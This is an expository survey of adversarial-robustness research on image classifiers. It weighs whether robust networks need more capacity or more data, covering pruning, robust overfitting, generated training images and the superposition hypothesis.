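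A ResNet-18 pruned to 110,000 weights keeps its original width and depth, so it differs somewhat from a small network with 110,000 weights. Storing it also requires recording which positions are non-zero. This takes about 8 extra bits per surviving weight, which is modest if each weight is stored as a 32-bit number. Removing whole filters gives a smaller network that ordinary hardware can run faster, but it usually reduces robustness more. With 90% removed this way, HARP scored 41.59% and the best method, TwinRep, scored 44.30%.

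FlyingBird trains a fairly robust network while keeping only a small part of it active at any time. It holds the share of weights at zero constant throughout training, but regularly removes some weights and restores others elsewhere. Training may therefore need a large choice of possible connections more than it needs many connections at once.

*HYDRA* (2020) treats pruning as a search. It gives each weight an importance score, and training adjusts the scores to lower the adversarial loss of the network that keeps only the highest-scoring weights. The search also found robust subnetworks inside networks that were not robust. A related method, RST, searches a network whose weights still have their random initial values. In the benchmark, it found a VGG-16 subnetwork with 26.99% robust accuracy without changing any of the weights it kept. This accuracy is far too low for a good classifier,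 but it shows that choosing connections can produce some robustness without training the weights.

### Why training misses robust solutions

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, argue that small models often have good robust solutions that adversarial training with a constant perturbation budget fails to find. They cite pruned networks as an example. These solutions are hard to find partly because a slight change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation.

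They illustrate this with a model that has one weight θ, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, so a lower θ gives a lower loss. If θ is positive, the attacker increases the loss most by raising the input to $1+\varepsilon$. If θ is negative, the attacker lowers the input to $1-\varepsilon$. The slope of the adversarial loss therefore jumps at θ = 0, from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$.

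With a budget of 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, so training can still lower the loss by reducing θ. With a budget of 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives every input the same score. This constant answer is the right one here because the attacker can push the input past zero. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget makes a constant answer optimal for any linear classifier.

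A deep network can get stuck giving the same answer for every input even when better solutions exist. On CIFAR-10, larger budgets made the gradients smaller at the start of training, so the network moved away from its starting weights more slowly. Late in training, larger budgets kept the gradients large, and the weights kept moving instead of settling.

Narrow networks can also fail because their ReLU units die, meaning that the units output zero for every training image. An attacker cannot influence a dead unit, so adversarial training tends to produce dead units. If all the units in a layer die, no gradient reaches the layers before it and the network gives the same answer for every image. This is more likely in a narrow layer because it has fewer units. Dead layers would explain why the smallest MNIST networks gave constant answers, although Ye and colleagues describe the failure as getting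 stuck at a saddle point, a flat place in the loss that is not a minimum.

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a budget of zero and raising it gradually. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, this increased accuracy under Square Attack from 80.4% to 83.2%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it increased accuracy under a 100-step attack from 42.7% to 44.3%. The gains show that a constant budget wastes some of a network's capacity, but they are much smaller than the gains from pruning on MNIST, so pruning is still the stronger evidence that small networks have robust solutions that training doesn't find.

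### Images that only larger networks learn

The most direct evidence on the other side comes from research on distillation, in which a small student network learns to copy the outputs of a larger teacher network. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of two kinds of adversarial training and each of four robust teachers. They took each network at its peak robust accuracy and, for each architecture, counted the training images that all 60 networks got wrong or all 60 got right.

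| Architecture | Parameters | All 60 wrong | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | about 2 million | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | about 37 million | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | about 46 million | 1,559 | 16,397 |

They call the images in the "all 60 wrong" column robustly unlearnable for that architecture. For several thousand images, every ResNet-18 failed but at least one WideResNet succeeded. Mislabelled or unrecognisable pictures can't fully explain this, because the larger networks should have failed on those too. Chance can't explain it either, because the failures recurred across seeds and training methods.

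The number of images that every run got right (last column) did not grow with size, and it was lowest for the largest network. Extra capacity let the networks learn more images in at least some runs, but it did not make learning more reliable. The architectures also differ in more than size, especially MobileNet-V2, which uses a kind of convolution that needs less computation.

These are training images, so a larger network might get some of them right by memorising them, which would not help with new images. Every network also started from random weights, as the tiny MNIST networks did before pruning showed that they could be robust. The counts therefore measure what these training methods achieve at each size, not what a ResNet-18 can represent.

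The paper's theory assumes a student network that can detect one robust feature but not another, because the weights that would detect the second are fixed at zero. It proves that forcing this student to fit images that contain only the second feature makes it memorise noise, which an attacker can then exploit even on images the student could otherwise classify robustly. The theorem shows what happens if a small network can't represent a feature, but it doesn't establish whether real small networks have this limitation.

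Even so, the theory suggests that a small network can become more robust without being enlarged if it is not forced to fit images that are too hard for it. Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was confident about those images with one that was uncertain. Averaged over five distillation methods, students of the confident teacher had an AutoAttack accuracy of 40.68%, and students of the uncertain one had 50.59%. More robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. These results agree with the law of robustness, in which so many parameters are needed because the network must fit noise smoothly.

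Pruning could help show whether the unlearnable images are due to training or to a shortage of capacity. If someone pruned a robust WideResNet to the size of a ResNet-18 and it still classified many of the 5,217 images robustly, the problem would be in training. If pruning made it fail on exactly those images, that would suggest a shortage of capacity, although a better pruning method might still recover some of them.

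### Moderate capacity after training

The moderate-capacity argument must distinguish the size of the finished classifier from the size that training needs. On MNIST, a network with 13,000 parameters can represent a robust classifier, but training usually needs a larger network to find it. On CIFAR-10, keeping about 1% of a ResNet-18's weights can preserve most of its robustness. These results support the fourth premise, that a network of moderate size can compute the robust features, but only up to the level of robustness that the original network reached.

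In these CIFAR-10 experiments, that level was below 50%. The leading network on RobustBench scores 28 points more than the ResNet-18 that HARP pruned to 1% of its weights. The robust features that account for this difference may also fit into a small network, or they may need a larger one. Pruning a ResNet-18 cannot show which is true, because the ResNet-18 never learned those features.

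## Training data as the competing explanation

The ResNet-18 may have missed those robust features because it saw too few images rather than because it had too few weights. On this view, existing networks are already large enough but need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made an early case for this view in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the attacked training images, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images. Like the network of Yang and colleagues, it was large enough to fit its training images.

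### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require more data even when the robust classifier is no more complex than the ordinary one. In their Gaussian model, the points with label $y$ (+1 or −1) form a cloud in $d$ dimensions centred at $y\theta$, where θ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers. Every coordinate has noise with standard deviation σ.

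Suppose $d$ = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. A learner with a single example can use it as its list of weights, after reversing the signs if the label is −1. For a new input, the weighted sum is on average 10,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors almost never occur.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by half the total size of the weights. If the learner sets its weights from a single example, they are mostly noise and their total size is about 40,700. The attacker can then shift the sum by about 20,300, twice the sum's average lead, so nearly every attack succeeds. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, most of the noise cancels and the total size falls to about 11,700. The attacker can then shift the sum by about 5,800, and nearly every attack fails.

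In general, about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for a robust classifier in this model, up to a constant. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack. In the proof, the best prediction from the examples is that new inputs from the two classes will form clouds around $\bar z$ and $-\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the best estimate of θ. With few examples, every entry of $\bar z$ is close to zero, so the attacker can move both clouds to the origin, where they coincide and no classifier can tell them apart.

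The ordinary and the robust classifier are both linear, with 10,000 weights each. Only data is lacking here, so a larger model would not help.

Their binary model, in which each input value is +1 or −1, generalizes Nakkiran's toy problem. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but the same rounding step removes that need, so a single example is enough at any perturbation budget below 1.

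MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned these thresholds itself, so the change only reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no significant difference.

### A label that one tiny number reveals

The gap can be far larger than $\sqrt{d}$. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a task for any training set, however large:

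1. Take the number of training examples $n$, say 50,000, and set the number of coordinates to $d = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 7$, which is 23.
2. Draw the first 22 coordinates at random, each +1 or −1. There are $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, possible strings.
3. Toss a coin for every possible string to fix a function φ, which gives the string's label.
4. Set the last coordinate to δφ, where δ is tiny. Its sign reveals the label.

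As in Nakkiran's task with one revealing number, a classifier that uses only that number has perfect standard accuracy, while one that rounds the other coordinates and looks up φ is perfectly robust. In this task, the second classifier is robust to any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.

To learn the robust classifier, though, an algorithm has to discover φ from examples. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the last coordinate to zero, which leaves only the string. The training set contains at most 50,000 of the 4.2 million strings, or 1.2%. The labels of the other strings were separate coin tosses, so any algorithm gets half of them wrong on average. Even if it makes no mistakes on the strings it has seen, its average error under attack is at least

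$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right) \approx 49.4\%.$$

The choice of $d$ keeps this figure above 49% for every $n$. Each extra coordinate doubles the number of strings, so the data needed for a robust classifier grows exponentially with the dimension.

This example doesn't distinguish a lack of data from a lack of capacity. For a typical φ, the classifier must be able to store a table of 4.2 million entries, however many examples it sees. Nakkiran's function is fixed, so a designer could build it into the classifier without any data. Prach and Lampert add the data requirement by making the function unknown. The Gaussian model is therefore better evidence that data alone can be the obstacle, although the gap it establishes is much smaller.

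### Robust accuracy and the size of the training set

To measure the effect of data on real images, Prach and Lampert used 1-Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the largest allowed perturbation, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, so the scores are enough to certify robustness without extra computation. The largest allowed perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of 36/255, or about 0.14, well below the usual 0.5.

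In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, up to about 62% with all 50,000 images. Smaller subsets were repeated more often so that every run took the same amount of computation. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

The results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) fit the same S-shaped curve. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 stays near chance with few training images, then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number. On MNIST, it flattens as it approaches 100%.

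If the straight part of the CIFAR-10 curve continued, 90% certified accuracy would take between five and six more doublings, or about 2.4 million images. When Prach and Lampert added up to a million generated images, certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size, perhaps partly because the generated images were of lower quality. Another team's 1-Lipschitz network reached 78.1% with a million generated images and a more carefully designed training setup.

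Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern under PGD attacks. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. For each training set size, they reported the best result across several training budgets and model sizes, so the pattern does not depend on one particular network.

### Directions in which images barely vary

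In the task with 23 coordinates, the easily learned feature is tiny. Prach and Lampert looked for something similar in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 components, converted the result back into images, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on those images.

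| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The ordinary network reached 85% using directions that hold only 2% of the variance. Images from different classes lie so close together in these directions that the 1-Lipschitz network could not fit even the training images robustly.

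The first 16 components have the opposite problem. Both networks could use them to fit the training images, and the 1-Lipschitz network did so robustly, but neither did well on new images. Prach and Lampert compare these components to the 22 random coordinates, which are large but hard to learn from.

The comparison is imperfect because the 22 coordinates fully determine the label, whereas 16 components leave an extremely blurred picture that may not. If it doesn't, more data would not help. Components 17 to 512, which account for about half of the certified accuracy, also have no counterpart in the theorem. The experiment does show that a robust network cannot use some information that an ordinary network can learn easily. The remaining information is harder to learn from, but that could mean the network needs more images, a more complex function, or both.

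### Fitting the training set robustly

Prach and Lampert also tested whether their robust networks were too small for the training data. They trained two of them for 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10 without random crops or flips, using a loss that rewards a wide margin between the classes. One of them, a plain fully connected network with eight layers, reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, about seven times their usual budget. Both networks did much worse on test images.

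The design of 1-Lipschitz networks doesn't explain the failure either. Prach and Lampert built an architecture that reached 93.2% standard accuracy but zero certified accuracy with one setting of the loss. With another setting, it reached 76.8% standard and 61.7% certified accuracy.

A network that fits its training set robustly is large enough to represent a function that classifies correctly throughout the neighbourhood of every training image. On the moderate-capacity view, low robust accuracy on test images is therefore not in itself evidence that networks are too small.

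But a network that fits its training data robustly may still be too small to be robust on unseen images. It can fit the neighbourhoods of 50,000 training images by storing them one by one, while a function that is robust on nearly all photographs may be far more complex, as the bounds of Li and colleagues allow. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but they expect larger models to help once there is much more data.

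### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can even become less robust on new images as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually improves or holds steady as a network fits its training set more closely, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is first reduced. It then falls while the loss on attacked training images continues to drop.

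| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping training when robust accuracy peaks avoids the later loss. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped early, was about as robust as TRADES and other methods that had seemed clearly better. They chose the stopping point by test accuracy in these comparisons, which slightly inflates the result, but they found a nearly equivalent point using 1,000 images held out from training.

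They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering or mixing the training images. Only adding 500,000 photographs, which an ordinary classifier had labelled, did significantly better than early stopping. Combined with early stopping, the extra images raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%.

Network size still matters when training data is limited. Rice and colleagues tested whether smaller networks would be more robust by training WideResNets of different widths on the same 50,000 images. Robust overfitting occurred at every width, but the best robust accuracy during training kept rising as the networks got wider.

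### Generated images

Since then, most of the additional data has come from diffusion models, which produce new images by removing noise step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of generated images while keeping the network and the number of training steps fixed. The table gives the network's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a WRN-28-10 with about 37 million parameters.

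| Generated images | At the best point in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 images, and the best accuracy rose by 10 points without adding parameters. The number of training steps was constant, so the gain came from the extra images. In the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, by contrast, more images also meant more training steps.

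The gain does not clearly show a shortage of data in the sense of the sample-size theorems. The diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so it added no new photographs. The theorems limit what any algorithm can learn from a given set of examples, including an algorithm that first trains a diffusion model. The 50,000 images must therefore have contained enough information for at least 64.5% robust accuracy, and ordinary adversarial training did not extract it.

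Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, extracted some of that information without generating images. They trained a WRN-34-10 to make its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 55.27% to 57.71%, and standard accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. The technique also helped when training included 50 million generated images, raising the robust accuracy of a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, from 71.31% to 72.03%.

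Earlier work mostly attributes the benefit of generated images to their quality. Wang and colleagues found that training on images closer to the real distribution produced more robust networks. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the most important factor. They point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on generated images needed fewer independent directions in their internal features to classify accurately.

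*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 existing vision models and finds that size mattered more than data. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. But the attacks used visible changes, such as coloured masks, blur and changes of artistic style, with no limit on their size and no access to gradients. The models also differed in design and training, and those with more data tended to be larger. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about worst-case perturbations within a small budget.

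More relevant experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains levelled off after 500,000 images partly because the WRN-28-10 lacked the capacity to use more. Short training also contributed, since with 20 million images the same network's robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. With a million images and equal training, a WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, was 2.2 points more robust than the WRN-28-10. With 50 million images, its lead was 3.5 points, although the two networks' training settings differed.

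As the number of generated images grew, accuracy on attacked training images fell while accuracy on attacked test images rose. Robustly fitting 50,000 images therefore doesn't show that the same network could fit millions. In certified training, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that generated images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.28 points and nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, whether 1 million or 10 million were used. Yet the best certified accuracy at 8/255 was only 41.78%. When a network does almost as badly on its training images as on new ones, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help much, and the remaining errors must come from the network, the training method or the certificate.

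## Too little capacity as a cause of fragile features

If the remaining errors come from the network itself, its layers may be too narrow for the features they represent. The moderate-capacity argument assumes that non-robust features use up capacity. The superposition hypothesis reverses cause and effect, proposing that features become fragile because the network has too little capacity to keep them apart.

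A layer with $d$ units turns an image into $d$ numbers, the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space. Research on superposition usually assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space. (Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any function of the image.) If the directions are all at right angles to each other, the next layer can recover the strength of each feature without being affected by the others. But at most $d$ directions can be at right angles in $d$ dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents more than $d$ features, so some directions are not at right angles, and a change in one feature alters the measured strength of others. This effect is called interference.

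### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The inner product of any two is −1/2. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer's output is $h = a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$, and the reading for feature 1 is

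$$v_1\cdot h = a_1-\tfrac12 a_2-\tfrac12 a_3.$$

When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the original strengths exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well if features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most images.

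An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary images rarely contain. Suppose only feature 1 is present and the attacker can change each feature's strength by 0.2. Lowering feature 1 and raising the other two cuts the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 0.6. If each feature had its own dimension, the reading would fall only to 0.8. The readings for features 2 and 3 are still negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and its output doesn't show that the attacker raised those features.

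The effect grows with the number of features. If 1,000 features share 250 dimensions evenly, the inner product of two directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.055. Changing all the other features by 0.01 in random directions disturbs the reading of one feature by about 0.017. A network can learn a threshold that removes such small disturbances. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can disturb the reading by about 0.55, which would exceed the threshold.

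If an attacker can change the feature strengths only by a limited amount in ℓ2 norm, and $M$ features are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the largest change the attacker can make in a reading is $\sqrt{M/d}$ times what it would be if each feature had its own dimension. This factor is about 1.22 for the three features above and 2 for the 1,000 features.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements without being designed to. In one example, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing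 in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition is a noisy simulation of a larger network with a separate neuron for each feature. They also found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) examined this link further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. Making the features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack, but vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs.

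Adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks. Many became more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, and Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others. They argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network must give up the advantage of simulating a larger one. It would have to be larger to represent the same features robustly.

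### A dimension for every class

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the hypothesis on a classification task. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to $m$ dimensions and then computes one score per class. The researchers can recheck the correct class after an attack by adding up the evidence, and they count the attack as successful only if that class has not changed.

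An attack can succeed with only four classes in two dimensions. Suppose the directions for classes 1 and 3 are opposite, the directions for classes 2 and 4 are also opposite, and the two pairs are at right angles. The score for class 1 is then its own evidence minus the evidence for class 3. If the evidence is 0.6 for class 1, 0.5 for class 2 and zero for the others, the network chooses class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.2 lowers the score for class 1 to 0.4, so the network chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence.

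When $m=k$, the network learned a separate direction for each class, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested. When they kept the width fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
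|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

These figures also count mistakes the network would make without an attack, which may be why they are below 100% even with one class per dimension.

Crowding may not be the only cause of the fall along each row. With more classes, the two largest amounts of evidence tend to be closer together, which makes the task harder. This could explain why the network with five classes did worse than the one with two, although neither had to share dimensions. More classes also give an attacker more inputs to manipulate. The zero successes at $m=k$ are better evidence, because the attacker could not exploit interference there.

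Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Whether it is sufficient depends on the arrangement and the task. If three classes are represented by directions 120 degrees apart, the score for class $c$ is $1.5a_c-0.5(a_1+a_2+a_3)$, where $a_c$ is the strength of the evidence for that class. Interference lowers every score by the same amount, so the class with the most evidence always wins, with or without an attack. The same arrangement causes errors if the network has to recover the exact strengths.

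Classifiers that are vulnerable without superposition are easy to find. In Nakkiran's toy problem, for example, the plain sum is fragile even though the classifier has only one quantity to represent.

### Fragile in the network or fragile in the image

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if an attacker can reverse it by changing the image slightly. But Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction is at right angles to those that affect the decision or overlaps with them. If so, giving a network more dimensions could make some fragile features robust.

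Extra dimensions cannot make every fragile feature robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, each weak feature is an input number, and an attacker can shift its average to the wrong side of zero. Giving each number its own dimension would not make it harder to shift.

The two accounts also explain transfer differently. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to predictive patterns that separately trained networks both learn. In the toy task, attacks transferred well when two networks had arranged their class directions similarly, which depended on which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the evidence for different classes was independent, but when correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. For photographs, both explanations could be partly right, because patterns in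 the data influence how a network arranges its features.

### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores, and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column shows how well the overlaps between class directions predict an attack's effect on the eight classes other than the original and the new one.

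| Dimensions for 10 classes | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation with predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

Interference between classes explains the pattern of the attack very well with two dimensions but explains little with ten, where the attacks work just as well. The widest network withstood the attack on about 15% of the images it had classified correctly, and the narrowest on about 20%. Giving every class its own dimension removed successful attacks in the toy task but made almost no difference in these networks.

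This result does not rule out the hypothesis, because the bottleneck controls crowding only among the class directions, and earlier layers may still pack many features together. In that case, however, the experiment provides no evidence that more dimensions would make an image classifier robust.

A wide layer may not use all its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues removed the bottleneck from a network with 384 dimensions and strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the layer's output fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted effect rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The number of units in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how crowded its features are.

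### Adversarial training in narrow and wide networks

If crowding makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in a network of fixed width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

Nobody knows in advance which features an image network uses, so they estimated the number with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's output from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number in the list stands for a possible feature. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity over many images, the effective number of features is

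$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of the four has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units.

Adversarial training reduced the number of features in some networks and increased it in others. Among networks with one hidden layer, the narrowest (8 units or filters) lost features on every task, while the widest (512 units or 64 filters) gained features even with ten classes. The effect shifted towards fewer features as tasks got harder. The number could double with two classes, but fell by as much as 60% with ten.

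In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in late layers increased as much as fourfold. When the network was a quarter of its usual width, the number in late layers no longer increased. According to Bereska and colleagues, networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks short of capacity drop features.

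These results contradict a uniform reduction, but they don't rule out crowding as a cause of fragility. A wide layer may have unused dimensions, in which case extra features need not overlap. Measuring growth relative to a network's own starting point doesn't show whether the network has more features than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues also leave open whether the added features cause the robustness.

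Wide networks nevertheless used more features when adversarially trained, which is a problem for the moderate-capacity argument. If robustness mainly meant discarding unnecessary features, these networks should have needed fewer features even though they had room for more.

### Why robust networks drop features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* combines the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so fewer features have to share its dimensions. Its main evidence is the toy model in which a network with 20 dimensions had to reconstruct its input. Of the 100 features, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 that were non-robust.

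The design of the data makes this result less surprising. Robust features took values up to 6, while non-robust ones never exceeded 0.2. The attacker's ℓ2 budget was 10% of the average length of an input, more than four times the largest value of a non-robust feature. Ignoring such a feature adds little to the network's squared error, at most 0.04.

The task also had no class labels, so the toy model shows that adversarial training discards faint features, but not that it discards ones that matter for classification.

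In a version of the toy model with only one kind of feature, adversarial training also led the network to drop more features than standard training did, but this difference was consistent only at intermediate levels of sparsity. The four levels in the experiment were chosen from that range. At lower sparsity, networks trained either way dropped most features, and at very high sparsity they kept all of them.

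### Measuring superposition

Most of the direct evidence comes from toy models because measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features. Gorton and Lewis measure it as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. If each represented feature has a direction of length 1, this equals the number of represented features per dimension.

The measure depends on the scale of the weights, so it can't simply be carried over from the toy networks to image classifiers. Doubling every weight quadruples the measure, although in many classifiers this wouldn't change any predictions. In the toy networks, scale matters because the same weights compress and reconstruct the input, so doubling them would spoil the reconstruction. When Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to the weights of sparse autoencoders, it no longer matched the known amount of superposition,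 while their own measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that amount.

Bereska and colleagues' estimate of the number of features changes with the autoencoder's size and training, and a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. They therefore recommend using the estimate to compare networks rather than to count features. They also found patterns they could not explain, such as cases where moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

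Gorton and Lewis measured superposition less directly, in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the duplicated channels described in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* might be one, because duplicates make activations easier to reconstruct even if the distinct features overlap just as much.

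They also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by pushing many features at once. However, an autoencoder may also need more features to reconstruct any input unlike its training data.

### Deep, narrow networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones. Making only the last stage of a WideResNet narrower also improved robustness. The hypothesis seems to predict the opposite, because a layer with fewer units has fewer dimensions.

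One reply is that superposition depends on the number of features as well as the number of neurons. If a deep network and a wide one learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, they might have similar amounts of superposition, with the deep network spreading its features over more layers. This argument holds only if different layers can represent different features. If every layer has to pass on the same information about the image, a narrow layer must pack more of it into each neuron.

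A narrow layer might also lead the network to keep fewer features rather than crowd the same number together. That would fit the losses that Bereska and colleagues measured in narrow networks, and it could make a narrow network more robust. But if narrowing a layer can either increase or reduce crowding, the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about width unless someone also counts the features. The results on deep, narrow networks are therefore evidence against a simple rule that wider layers are more robust, but they don't test the effect of crowding.

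### More dimensions or fewer features

If crowding makes features fragile, using more dimensions or representing fewer features would reduce the crowding. In the earlier example of 1,000 features in 250 dimensions, overlap doubles the largest change an ℓ2 attacker can make to a reading. Giving the network 1,000 dimensions would remove the overlap, and so would having it represent only 250 features.

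The first remedy is consistent with the view that robustness requires a larger model. If the classifier needs all 1,000 features, it needs four times the width. Making every layer of a network four times as wide would give most layers about 16 times as many weights. The toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues also fit this view, since widening the layer to match the number of classes eliminated successful attacks.

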